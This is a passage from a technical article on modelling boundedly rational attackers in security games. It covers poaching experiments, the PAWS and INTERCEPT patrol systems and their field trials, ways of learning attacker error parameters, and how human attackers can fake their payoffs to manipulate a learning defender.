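The patrol planned for an attacker who makes no mistakes guards B only a third of the time, so an attacker who cares mainly about avoiding guards goes there. In this example, the defender gains a lot by allowing for human error but very little by choosing the right model of it.

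### Success changes the next attack

In these experiments, every choice was in effect a first attack. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) had people return for five rounds over several weeks. Participants played poachers in a park of 25 cells with 96 animals and nine rangers. They saw the probability of meeting a ranger in each cell and chose one cell for a snare. About 38 people completed all five rounds of each version, and participants earned $7.60 on average, including a bonus for finishing.

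The first patrol was always maximin. After each round, the software fitted a model to the choices so far and calculated the next patrol. When Kar and colleagues fitted SUQR to the first round, the weight on coverage was positive, as if rangers attracted poachers. In one version it was 2.88, compared with −9.85 in the eight-gate games. A defender who believed this would do best to stop randomising and keep the rangers in fixed cells, which would leave other cells permanently unprotected.

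People had in fact avoided heavily guarded cells and chosen ones with low to moderate coverage. Kar and colleagues blame SUQR's assumption that each extra point of probability matters equally. They replaced the coverage probability p with

f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

In one version, the fitted values were δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, so a 20% chance of meeting a ranger counts as about 12%, and an 80% chance as about 92%. People in this game underrated small risks, whereas in prospect theory people overrate them. With this weighting curve added, the weight on coverage was negative again.

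The wrong sign may also arise because a maximin patrol sends more rangers to cells with more animals. Coverage and reward then rise together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The same fit gave reward a negative weight, which would mean that poachers prefer cells with fewer animals. If this correlation is the cause, the remedy is to observe choices under more than one patrol.

In the later rounds, people's past results affected their choices. Of those who succeeded in one round, 75% chose a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed. Some of this gap may reflect differences between people, since those who consistently prefer lightly guarded cells will both succeed more often and repeat their choices. But a model with independent errors, whether Selten's trembles or the standard logit noise, predicts no effect of past success.

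Kar and colleagues built the effect into a model called SHARP. For each kind of cell, it calculates

(successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

in each round and averages the results over the rounds so far. Call this average A. SHARP multiplies the weight on animals by 1 + dA and the weights on coverage and distance by 1 − dA, so that after many successes a poacher cares more about the animals and less about the rangers. The number d starts at 1/4 and rises to 1 as data accumulate. For kinds of cell that nobody has yet seen, SHARP borrows the results of the five most similar kinds.

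In the second round, every model except SHARP did significantly worse than repeating maximin. In one park layout, SUQR with the probability curve gave the defender −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin and −0.10 for SHARP. In another, SUQR didn't make up its early losses until the fifth round. All the first-round data came from a single patrol, so the models had to predict how people would respond to a different patrol without any data on it. SHARP did better than the other fitted models in every later round, partly because it gives past results little weight at first.

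People who attack computer networks also appear to learn. *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior* studied a game in which people attack machines that may be decoys. Two learning models most closely matched how participants' choices changed over time. One, a version of Thompson sampling, chooses each option with a probability that is about equal to its estimated chance of being the best. The other predicts results from memories of similar choices.

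### From the laboratory to patrol boats and parks

The US Coast Guard was using an error model before most of these experiments. *Game Theory for Security* (An and Tambe, 2012) describes PROTECT, a program that began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011 and later in New York as well. Earlier systems, such as ARMOR at Los Angeles airport, assumed an attacker who makes no mistakes, while PROTECT uses a quantal response model.

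PROTECT was evaluated by comparing its schedules with ones people had drawn up and by having a team of mock attackers analyse the patrols. Such tests can reveal predictable patterns or obvious gaps, but not whether a real terrorist would make the mistakes the model predicts. A direct test is possible when offences are common. An and Tambe mention a trial on the Los Angeles Metro, where the sheriff's department could measure the revenue recovered from fare evaders.

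De Nittis and Trovò point out that poachers attack often and put less effort into each attack, usually without watching the patrols for long. Poachers' errors should therefore matter more, and because frequent attacks produce more data, a park may be able to learn about those errors from its own records.

The main programme of this kind is PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security. It began in 2014 with SUQR, but researchers soon found that rangers miss most well-hidden snares, a problem that laboratory experiments don't have. A later model, CAPTURE, therefore had two layers. The first used a formula similar to SUQR's to estimate the chance that poachers attack a cell. The second estimated the chance that rangers notice an attack, given the terrain and how much they patrol.

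The chance that poachers are present and the chance that rangers detect them are hard to separate. If rangers find snares in a cell on 5% of their visits, poachers may be there 5% of the time and always leave obvious traces, or they may be there all the time and nearly always escape notice. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) reports that CAPTURE could predict near-certain attacks in 80% of cells, a forecast that rangers can't use to decide where to go.

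The researchers tried several repairs to the behavioural model, CAPTURE, but all of them failed, so they replaced it with *decision trees*. A decision tree sorts areas by a series of questions, such as whether a road is nearby and whether there are many animals. Their system, INTERCEPT, combined several classifiers based on such trees. They compared 41 models on records from 2003 to 2015 from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, which they divided into 2,522 cells of one square kilometre. INTERCEPT's predictive score was 3.5 times CAPTURE's. It also ran much faster than CAPTURE, which took about six hours, and rangers could read its rules.

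Kar and colleagues removed about 10% of the data from the test sets because those cells had the same features as cells in the training data but a different outcome. This made the test easier than real forecasting in one respect, since a park manager can't exclude such cells.

The result is still a serious problem for the behavioural models, but it doesn't show that poachers choose at random or that serious mistakes are as common as minor ones. Laboratory subjects make many choices among a few targets with known payoffs, whereas the park data contain a few recorded attacks spread over thousands of cells, and nobody knows what each cell is worth to a poacher. With data like the park's, a flexible statistical rule can beat a model whose assumptions are partly right.

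However, the decision trees predict where poachers will go if patrols stay much as they were, not how poachers would respond to a very different patrol. Past records can even mislead about that response. If rangers have always patrolled most where they expected poachers, patrols and attacks may rise together in the data, which could make it look as if patrols do no good.

In the newest work, *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2026), Kong, Wang and colleagues return to a two-layer model, estimating hidden poaching and the chance of detecting it separately, but they do not use SUQR. They correct a simple linear model's prediction with a neural network, taking neighbouring cells into account. On data from two Ugandan parks, this improved a standard measure of accuracy for rare events by 7.0% in Murchison Falls and 10.2% in Queen Elizabeth. They compared it with six other statistical models, including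 logistic regression and a transformer, but not with SUQR or decision trees. They train on at most three years of records, because changes in prices, staffing and land use make older data a poor guide.

### Finding more snares and having fewer of them

Kar and colleagues also sent rangers to areas that INTERCEPT had picked. In one month, the rangers found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares that poachers had not yet set. Their finds were ten times the historical average. This is encouraging, but the test was short and compared these patrols with past ones rather than with others in the same month. Rangers who expect to find something may also search harder.

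Later trials were larger. Kong and colleagues report that a successor to INTERCEPT was tested in a five-month controlled field trial. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes trials in Uganda and Cambodia of a system that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Rangers detected poaching in 38 cells in Murchison Falls and removed more than 1,000 snares from the Cambodian site in a single month. The trials showed that the system could distinguish areas of higher threat from areas of lower threat.

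Better use of records can help rangers even without a model of how poachers make mistakes. *Poaching patrol* (2016), a news report on work by ecologists at the University of York, describes a trial in Queen Elizabeth National Park that directed patrols using data on where different illegal activities occur. Rangers became more effective at detecting threats.

All these results concern detection. The number of snares rangers find depends on how many there are and what share of them rangers notice, so a rise can mean better patrols or more poaching. Suppose poachers set 100 snares a month and rangers find 5. If better predictions raise this to 20, finds quadruple, but the snares left in the park fall by only 16%, from 95 to 80. If poachers replace the snares they lose, the fall is smaller.

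Patrols may also discourage poachers from coming back. Kong and colleagues cite several studies in which more patrolling reduced poaching in a cell but moved some of it to neighbouring ones. If a patrol prevents ten attacks in one cell but seven of them happen in a neighbouring cell instead, the park has only three fewer attacks overall. To measure this net effect, researchers would have to vary patrols across large areas, ideally at random, and search all of them equally hard. The field tests described here show that good predictions can help rangers find more poaching, but they don't show how much poaching falls as a result.

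### What carries over to other attackers

Unlike terrorists and professional intruders, paid volunteers risk only a few cents, have little time to prepare, and are not selected for skill or determination. They also see exact probabilities and payoffs, which a real attacker would have to estimate. And because they must choose a target, the experiments can't test whether a patrol would deter someone from attacking at all.

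Some of these differences make the volunteers seem more careless than real attackers, and others make them seem more careful. A terrorist group that plans for months should misjudge fewer targets than someone who plays 40 games in 28 minutes. But participants in the experiments didn't have to watch the guards, a task in which a real attacker could make serious mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded players who failed to pick an obviously best target in two practice games, which removed some of the most careless people.

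Yang and colleagues accept that the conditions and participants differ from those of a real attack. But they reply that their models rest on features of human decision-making found in many other studies, and that a defender can adjust the numbers as evidence arrives. The experts' results support the first point, since they made the same kinds of mistake as the online workers, only somewhat less often, though they too were playing the same artificial game for small stakes.

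The fitted parameters vary between groups and games. The fitted λ for the eight-gate game was 0.76 in one group and 0.55 in another. SUQR's weight on coverage went from −9.85 to about −15 when the game grew to 24 targets, and it changed sign in the poaching game. Across these groups and games, people often miss the best target, and many of them prefer a lightly guarded target to a richer one. A defender can plan for those two tendencies without relying on any particular estimate.

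For a first deployment, Yang and colleagues suggest either using their fitted values or starting "conservatively", with values that give a patrol close to the standard equilibrium. The second option can be riskier. In the two-target example, a defender who assumes a nearly exact logit attacker (λ = 50) sets c at 0.63. Against an attacker who follows SUQR, that patrol loses 1.81, almost three times as much as the patrol for λ = 5. If attacks are rare, the defender may suffer several such losses before having enough evidence to change the patrol.

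## Learning an opponent's errors, and opponents who fake them

A defender who starts with borrowed parameters has to correct them as attacks come in. This takes more data than most defenders have, and it can fail badly if the attackers know the defender is learning from them.

### Fitting the logit formula to a record of attacks

The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the parameters that make the recorded attacks most probable. If zᵢᵐ is the number of attacks on target i under patrol m, and qᵢ(xᵐ; λ) is the logit probability of such an attack, the defender chooses λ to maximise

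Σₘ Σᵢ zᵢᵐ ln qᵢ(xᵐ; λ).

Suppose that the guard in the patrol example has spent half the time at A (c = 0.5), and 8 of 100 attacks have gone to B. At this patrol A is worth 1 to the attackers and B is worth 0.5. The likelihood is highest when the predicted share of attacks on B is exactly 8%, so

e^(0.5λ) = 92/8, which gives λ ≈ 4.9.

With only 100 attacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.4 to 6.3.

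This calculation assumes that the defender knows what the targets are worth to the attackers. If a successful attack on B is worth 1.5 to them instead of 1, A's lead at this patrol is only 0.25, and λ ≈ 9.8 fits the same record equally well. But the two fits give different predictions for other patrols. If the guard's share of time at A rises to 0.6, the fit that values B at 1 predicts that 27% of attacks will go to B, and the fit that values it at 1.5 predicts 73%.

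A second patrol can settle this. Let a and b be the values of A and B to the attackers. The logarithm of the ratio of attacks on A to attacks on B should be

λa(1 − c) − λbc.

If 27 of 100 attacks go to B at c = 0.6, the two patrols give two equations, and the solution is λa ≈ 9.7 and λb ≈ 4.8. A is therefore worth about twice as much as B. The defender can't separate λ from the scale of the payoffs using these data, but needs only the products λa and λb to predict attacks. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for λb from about 1.2 to 8.4.

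### How many patrols, and how many attacks

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, extended this method to any number of targets. In their model, each target's attractiveness is a straight line in its coverage probability, with its own slope and intercept, and λ is absorbed into these numbers. Adding the same amount to every target changes nothing, so the analyst can set one intercept to zero. With n targets, that leaves 2n − 1 unknowns. Each patrol gives n − 1 equations, one for each target's attack rate relative to the last target's. Two patrols fall one equation short, but three are enough. (The patrol example needed only two because a failed attack was assumed to be worth nothing.)

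The three patrols must differ enough that every target's coverage changes from one patrol to the next. If an analyst plots another target's coverage against the last target's, the three points also must not lie on a straight line. In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, more than 2,000 attacks per patrol brought the largest error in any predicted attack probability down to 0.02 or less. Haghtalab and colleagues think this is realistic for wildlife protection, since rangers in some areas find more than 1,000 snares a year. At that rate, though, three patrols would take about six years, and the earliest records could be out of date by then.

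Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, studied how the amount of data needed in the worst case grows with the number of targets, T. For a generalised version of SUQR, the model that weights coverage and rewards separately, it grows roughly as T log T. For a more flexible model, which assumes only that attack probabilities don't change abruptly as the patrol changes, it grows faster than T^T, more than a large park could ever collect. Real data can require less than the worst case, and the flexible model predicted poaching in Queen Elizabeth National Park better than SUQR did, using 655 recorded attacks from 2012. On laboratory data with about 40 attacks per patrol, SUQR did better. Sinha and colleagues estimated that two more years of park records, tripling the data, would cut SUQR's prediction error only from 1.8 to 1.64 on their logarithmic scale.

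The two papers give different advice because they make different assumptions. Haghtalab and colleagues recommend observing many attacks under each of a few patrols, while Sinha and colleagues want data on attacks under a wide variety of patrols. Three patrols are enough if the straight-line logit model is correct, because the defender can then use it to predict attacks under other patrols. Without that assumption, a good fit guarantees good predictions only for patrols like those in the data. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain why models that predict attacks accurately have sometimes led to poor patrols, since the best patrol may be unlike any that the defender has tried.

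A defender can also do without an attacker model. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, trained a neural network to predict the defender's payoff directly from the coverage probabilities, then searched for the patrol with the best predicted payoff. On payoffs between −1 and 1, its average error against simulated logit attackers was 0.004 with four targets and 0.104 with 128. Errors were about twice as large against attackers who followed prospect theory. The method doesn't require the attackers' payoffs, but training used 5,000 randomly chosen patrols for each game, each labelled with its exact expected payoff, while a real defender sees only a few patrols and a handful of attacks.

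### Why an imperfect opponent can be easier to learn from

Working out players' payoffs from their behaviour is called *inverse game theory*. An exact attacker reveals little, because each choice shows only that the chosen target was at least as good as the others. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, point out that a logit attacker also reveals how much worse the rejected targets are. If the attacker chooses targets j and k with probabilities yⱼ and yₖ, then

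Uⱼ − Uₖ = (1/λ) ln(yⱼ/yₖ).

This can matter even for a move that an exact follower would never make. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower always gets 1 from a good move and 0.9 from a bad one. The leader's payoffs are as follows.

| Leader's move | Follower makes the bad move | Follower makes the good move |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.9 |
| Second | −99 | 1.1 |

Against an exact follower, the leader should choose the second move and get 1.1. But a logit follower with λ = 8 makes the bad move 31% of the time, so the second move gives the leader about −30 on average and the first gives about 32. The leader could never learn from an exact follower's choices how close the follower's payoffs from its two moves are.

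Wu and colleagues prove that if the leader has m possible moves and can see the follower's exact probabilities, m well-chosen commitments reveal all the follower's payoff differences, however many moves the follower has. If the leader sees only one choice at a time, the number of observations needed is proportional to

m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²),

where n is the number of follower moves, δ the allowed chance of failure and ρ the smallest probability with which the follower makes any move during learning. The average error in the recovered payoffs is then at most ε/λ. With an exact follower, the number of observations can grow exponentially in the worst case.

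The result assumes that the leader already knows λ, can choose which commitments to test, and faces a follower whose choices really follow the logit formula. It also works best when λ is moderate. Suppose the defender in the patrol example knows λ and uses 100 attacks at c = 0.5 to estimate A's lead, whose true value is 0.5.

| λ | Expected attacks on B | Typical error in the estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
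| 0.5 | 44 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 50 | Practically none | No useful estimate |

At λ = 0.5, the attackers choose almost at random, so small sampling errors outweigh the difference between the targets. At λ = 50, the defender learns only that A is better. Wu and colleagues deal with very precise followers by testing new commitments until the follower's choices become more varied. Their method is more efficient than earlier ones, but some of their simulations used ten million observations, on games with around ten moves per player. In the two-target patrol, the defender can also learn easily from an exact attacker, because each new patrol can halve the range containing the tipping point. Noise becomes an advantage in larger games.

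### Answering as someone else would

All these methods assume that attackers choose targets for their value, without considering what the defender will learn. An attacker who expects the defender to adapt may do better with *imitative deception*, responding to the early patrols as an attacker with different payoffs would.

An exact attacker has the usual values, 2 for A and 1 for B. If the defender learns these values, the guard spends just under two thirds of the time at A, and the attacker gets 0.67 by attacking there. If the attacker instead answers every test patrol as if B were worth 3, the defender believes that any c above 2/5 will send the attacker to B, and sets c just below 2/5. The attacker then attacks A and gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, while the defender's loss rises from 0.33 to 0.60.

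Exaggerating further pays even more.

| Value of B that the attacker fakes | Patrol the defender chooses | Attacker's real payoff | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | Just under 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Just under 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Almost 8 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

At a faked value of 8, the attacker seems to want B four times as much as A. The defender's losses are in the same ratio, so the game looks zero-sum and the defender chooses the maximin patrol. Above 8, the defender would prefer an attack on B, which doesn't suit an attacker who has to keep up the pretence.

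Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found that a manipulated defender in a security game normally learns the maximin commitment, which can be computed without any data. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) describes the attacker's problem more generally. The follower considers every equilibrium that fake payoffs could lead the leader to learn, and picks the one that gives the follower the highest real payoff.

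In a poaching example from *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), a poacher who imitates another kind of poacher raises their own payoff from 0 to 1 and lowers the defender's from 1/2 to 0. The paper shows that a leader's worst-case loss has no limit, though the average loss in randomly generated games was small. *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (Nguyen and Xu, 2019) reports significant gains for the attacker and losses for the defender in simulations. A defender's potential loss therefore depends heavily on the payoffs.

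### When faking costs too much

An attacker who pretends has to hit worse targets while the defender is learning. When c is between 2/5 and 2/3, an attacker who pretends to value B at 3 has to attack B, and gives up 2 − 3c each time, which is 0.5 at c = 0.5. Each attack after the defender has adapted gains the attacker an extra 0.53, so the attacker needs about as many later attacks as faked ones to gain overall.

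The defender can change that price by choosing different test patrols.

| Guard's share of time at A during tests | Cost of each faked attack | Later attacks needed to recover ten faked ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.42 | 0.74 | 14 |

In tests close to the patrol that the defender would like to use, the attacker barely prefers A and so loses almost nothing by faking errors. Errors are much harder to fake in a test at 0.42, but A is less protected while that test lasts.

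Faking also makes little sense for a group that expects to attack only once or twice more, or that risks capture with every attack. If many independent poachers work in a park, one who fakes suffers all the losses from faking but shares the benefit of a weaker patrol with the others.

A single attacker can still distort the data from a larger group. *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, by Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, models a group in which most attackers follow the logit formula honestly and one attacker who optimizes exactly manipulates the data. The defender can't tell their attacks apart and fits a single λ to all of them. Maximum likelihood picks the λ at which the attackers' predicted average payoff equals the average in the data. The deceiver can therefore raise λ only by attacking high-payoff targets and lower it only by attacking low-payoff ones, so the learned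 value stays within a definite interval.

In the patrol example, suppose that c = 0.5, the honest attackers have λ = 5, and the deceiver makes one attack for every four of theirs. If the deceiver always attacks A, the defender learns λ ≈ 5.5. If the deceiver always attacks B, the share of attacks on B rises from 8% to 26%, and the defender learns λ ≈ 2.1. The defender then lowers c from about 0.47 to 0.34, because the attackers seem more error-prone and so more likely to attack B. This raises the deceiver's payoff from attacking A from 1.06 to 1.32. Each faked attack lowered the deceiver's payoff by 0.5, so the deceiver needs about two later attacks on A to make up for each one.

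### Defences against a faked record

Butler and colleagues calculate which true values of λ could have produced the learned one, given that the deceiver chose the most profitable distortion, and then pick the patrol that does best in the worst case over that range. In the example, if the defender assumes nothing about the deceiver's motives, a learned λ of 2.1 is consistent with a true λ anywhere from about 1.5 to 5. But this deceiver always gains by making λ look lower, so the true value must be 5.

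In simulations with 50 honest attacks on each of five patrols, this method gave the defender significantly higher payoffs than ignoring the deception, and it reduced the deceiver's gains. But the defender has to know everyone's payoffs and the deceiver's share of the attacks. The method also assumes the deceiver expects a naive defender. A deceiver who anticipated the correction might choose a different distortion.

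Another defence is to limit how the patrol responds to the data. In their work on manipulation, Gan and colleagues have the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule that assigns a patrol to each thing the defender might learn. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy, and a heuristic for when the attacker's possible payoffs are infinite in number or completely unknown. In their tests, both methods improved the defender's payoff significantly compared with ignoring manipulation.

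The patrol example shows how such a policy can work. Suppose that 95% of attackers value B at 1 and 5% value it at 3, and that any attacker who starts faking must keep faking. The table compares three policies.

| Response to evidence that B is worth 3 | Loss from attackers who value B at 1 | Loss from attackers who value B at 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe it: c just under 2/5 | 0.60 (they fake) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
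| Ignore it: c stays just under 2/3 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 0.45 |
| Set c just above 2/5 | 0.33 (they are honest) | 1.60 | 0.40 |

Under the third policy, anyone who claims to value B at 3 has to keep attacking B. An ordinary attacker gets only 0.4 from doing this, compared with 0.67 from being honest. The defender accepts a larger loss from the few attackers who really want B in order to stop the rest from imitating them. If attackers who really want B made up more than about 21% of the total, the defender would do better to believe the evidence, even though everyone else would fake it. The redesigned policy in the poaching example from *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* also discourages imitation, since the poacher would get −1 from imitating and 0 from being honest.

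The defender has to stick to the policy. After meeting an attacker who really values B at 3, the defender could cut the loss from 1.60 to 0.60 by lowering c slightly, but attackers who foresaw this would start faking again. The policy also fails against an attacker who can stop faking and disappear. An ordinary attacker who switches to A as soon as the patrol changes gets 1.2, and the defender finds out only afterwards.

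### Telling habit, learning and deceit apart

*Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2023) models an attacker who sometimes plays a best response and otherwise keeps attacking a favourite target whatever the defender does. The defender bases each move on what both sides did in the previous round, using a rule that fixes a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs. This strategy beats the strong Stackelberg commitment when the attacker mostly sticks to the favourite target, and its loss is bounded when the attacker mostly plays best responses.

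A defender can detect a habit by changing the patrol. If A's lead shrinks but the share of attacks on B stays the same, the attackers are not responding to the patrol, at least over that range.

Attackers who are still learning are harder to identify, because their behaviour changes even when the patrol doesn't. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt, and a defender's error can be large when that assumption is wrong. Suppose the guard spends a year at c = 0.5 and the next at c = 0.6, while experience raises the attackers' λ from 5 to 10. The share of attacks on B rises from 7.6% to 11.9%. A defender who fits one logit model to both years will estimate λb as zero and conclude that the attackers don't care about B. Alternating the two patrols every few weeks would avoid this, because attackers would face both patrols at each stage of learning. Records of which attacks succeeded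 also help, because a learner tends to repeat what worked, while an attacker with a fixed habit doesn't respond to results.

A defender may be unable to detect deceit from the attack record. In the example where an ordinary attacker pretends to value B at 3, both the pretender and the attacker being imitated hit B during the tests and A afterwards. More data of the same kind only makes the defender more confident in the wrong answer. The defender needs evidence that the attacker either can't control or has no reason to fake, such as the black-market price of what poachers take, messages seized from a group, or attacks made before anyone knew that the defender was keeping records. It would also be suspicious if the attacker changed behaviour after learning that the records affect the patrol, especially if the new choices earned the attacker less.
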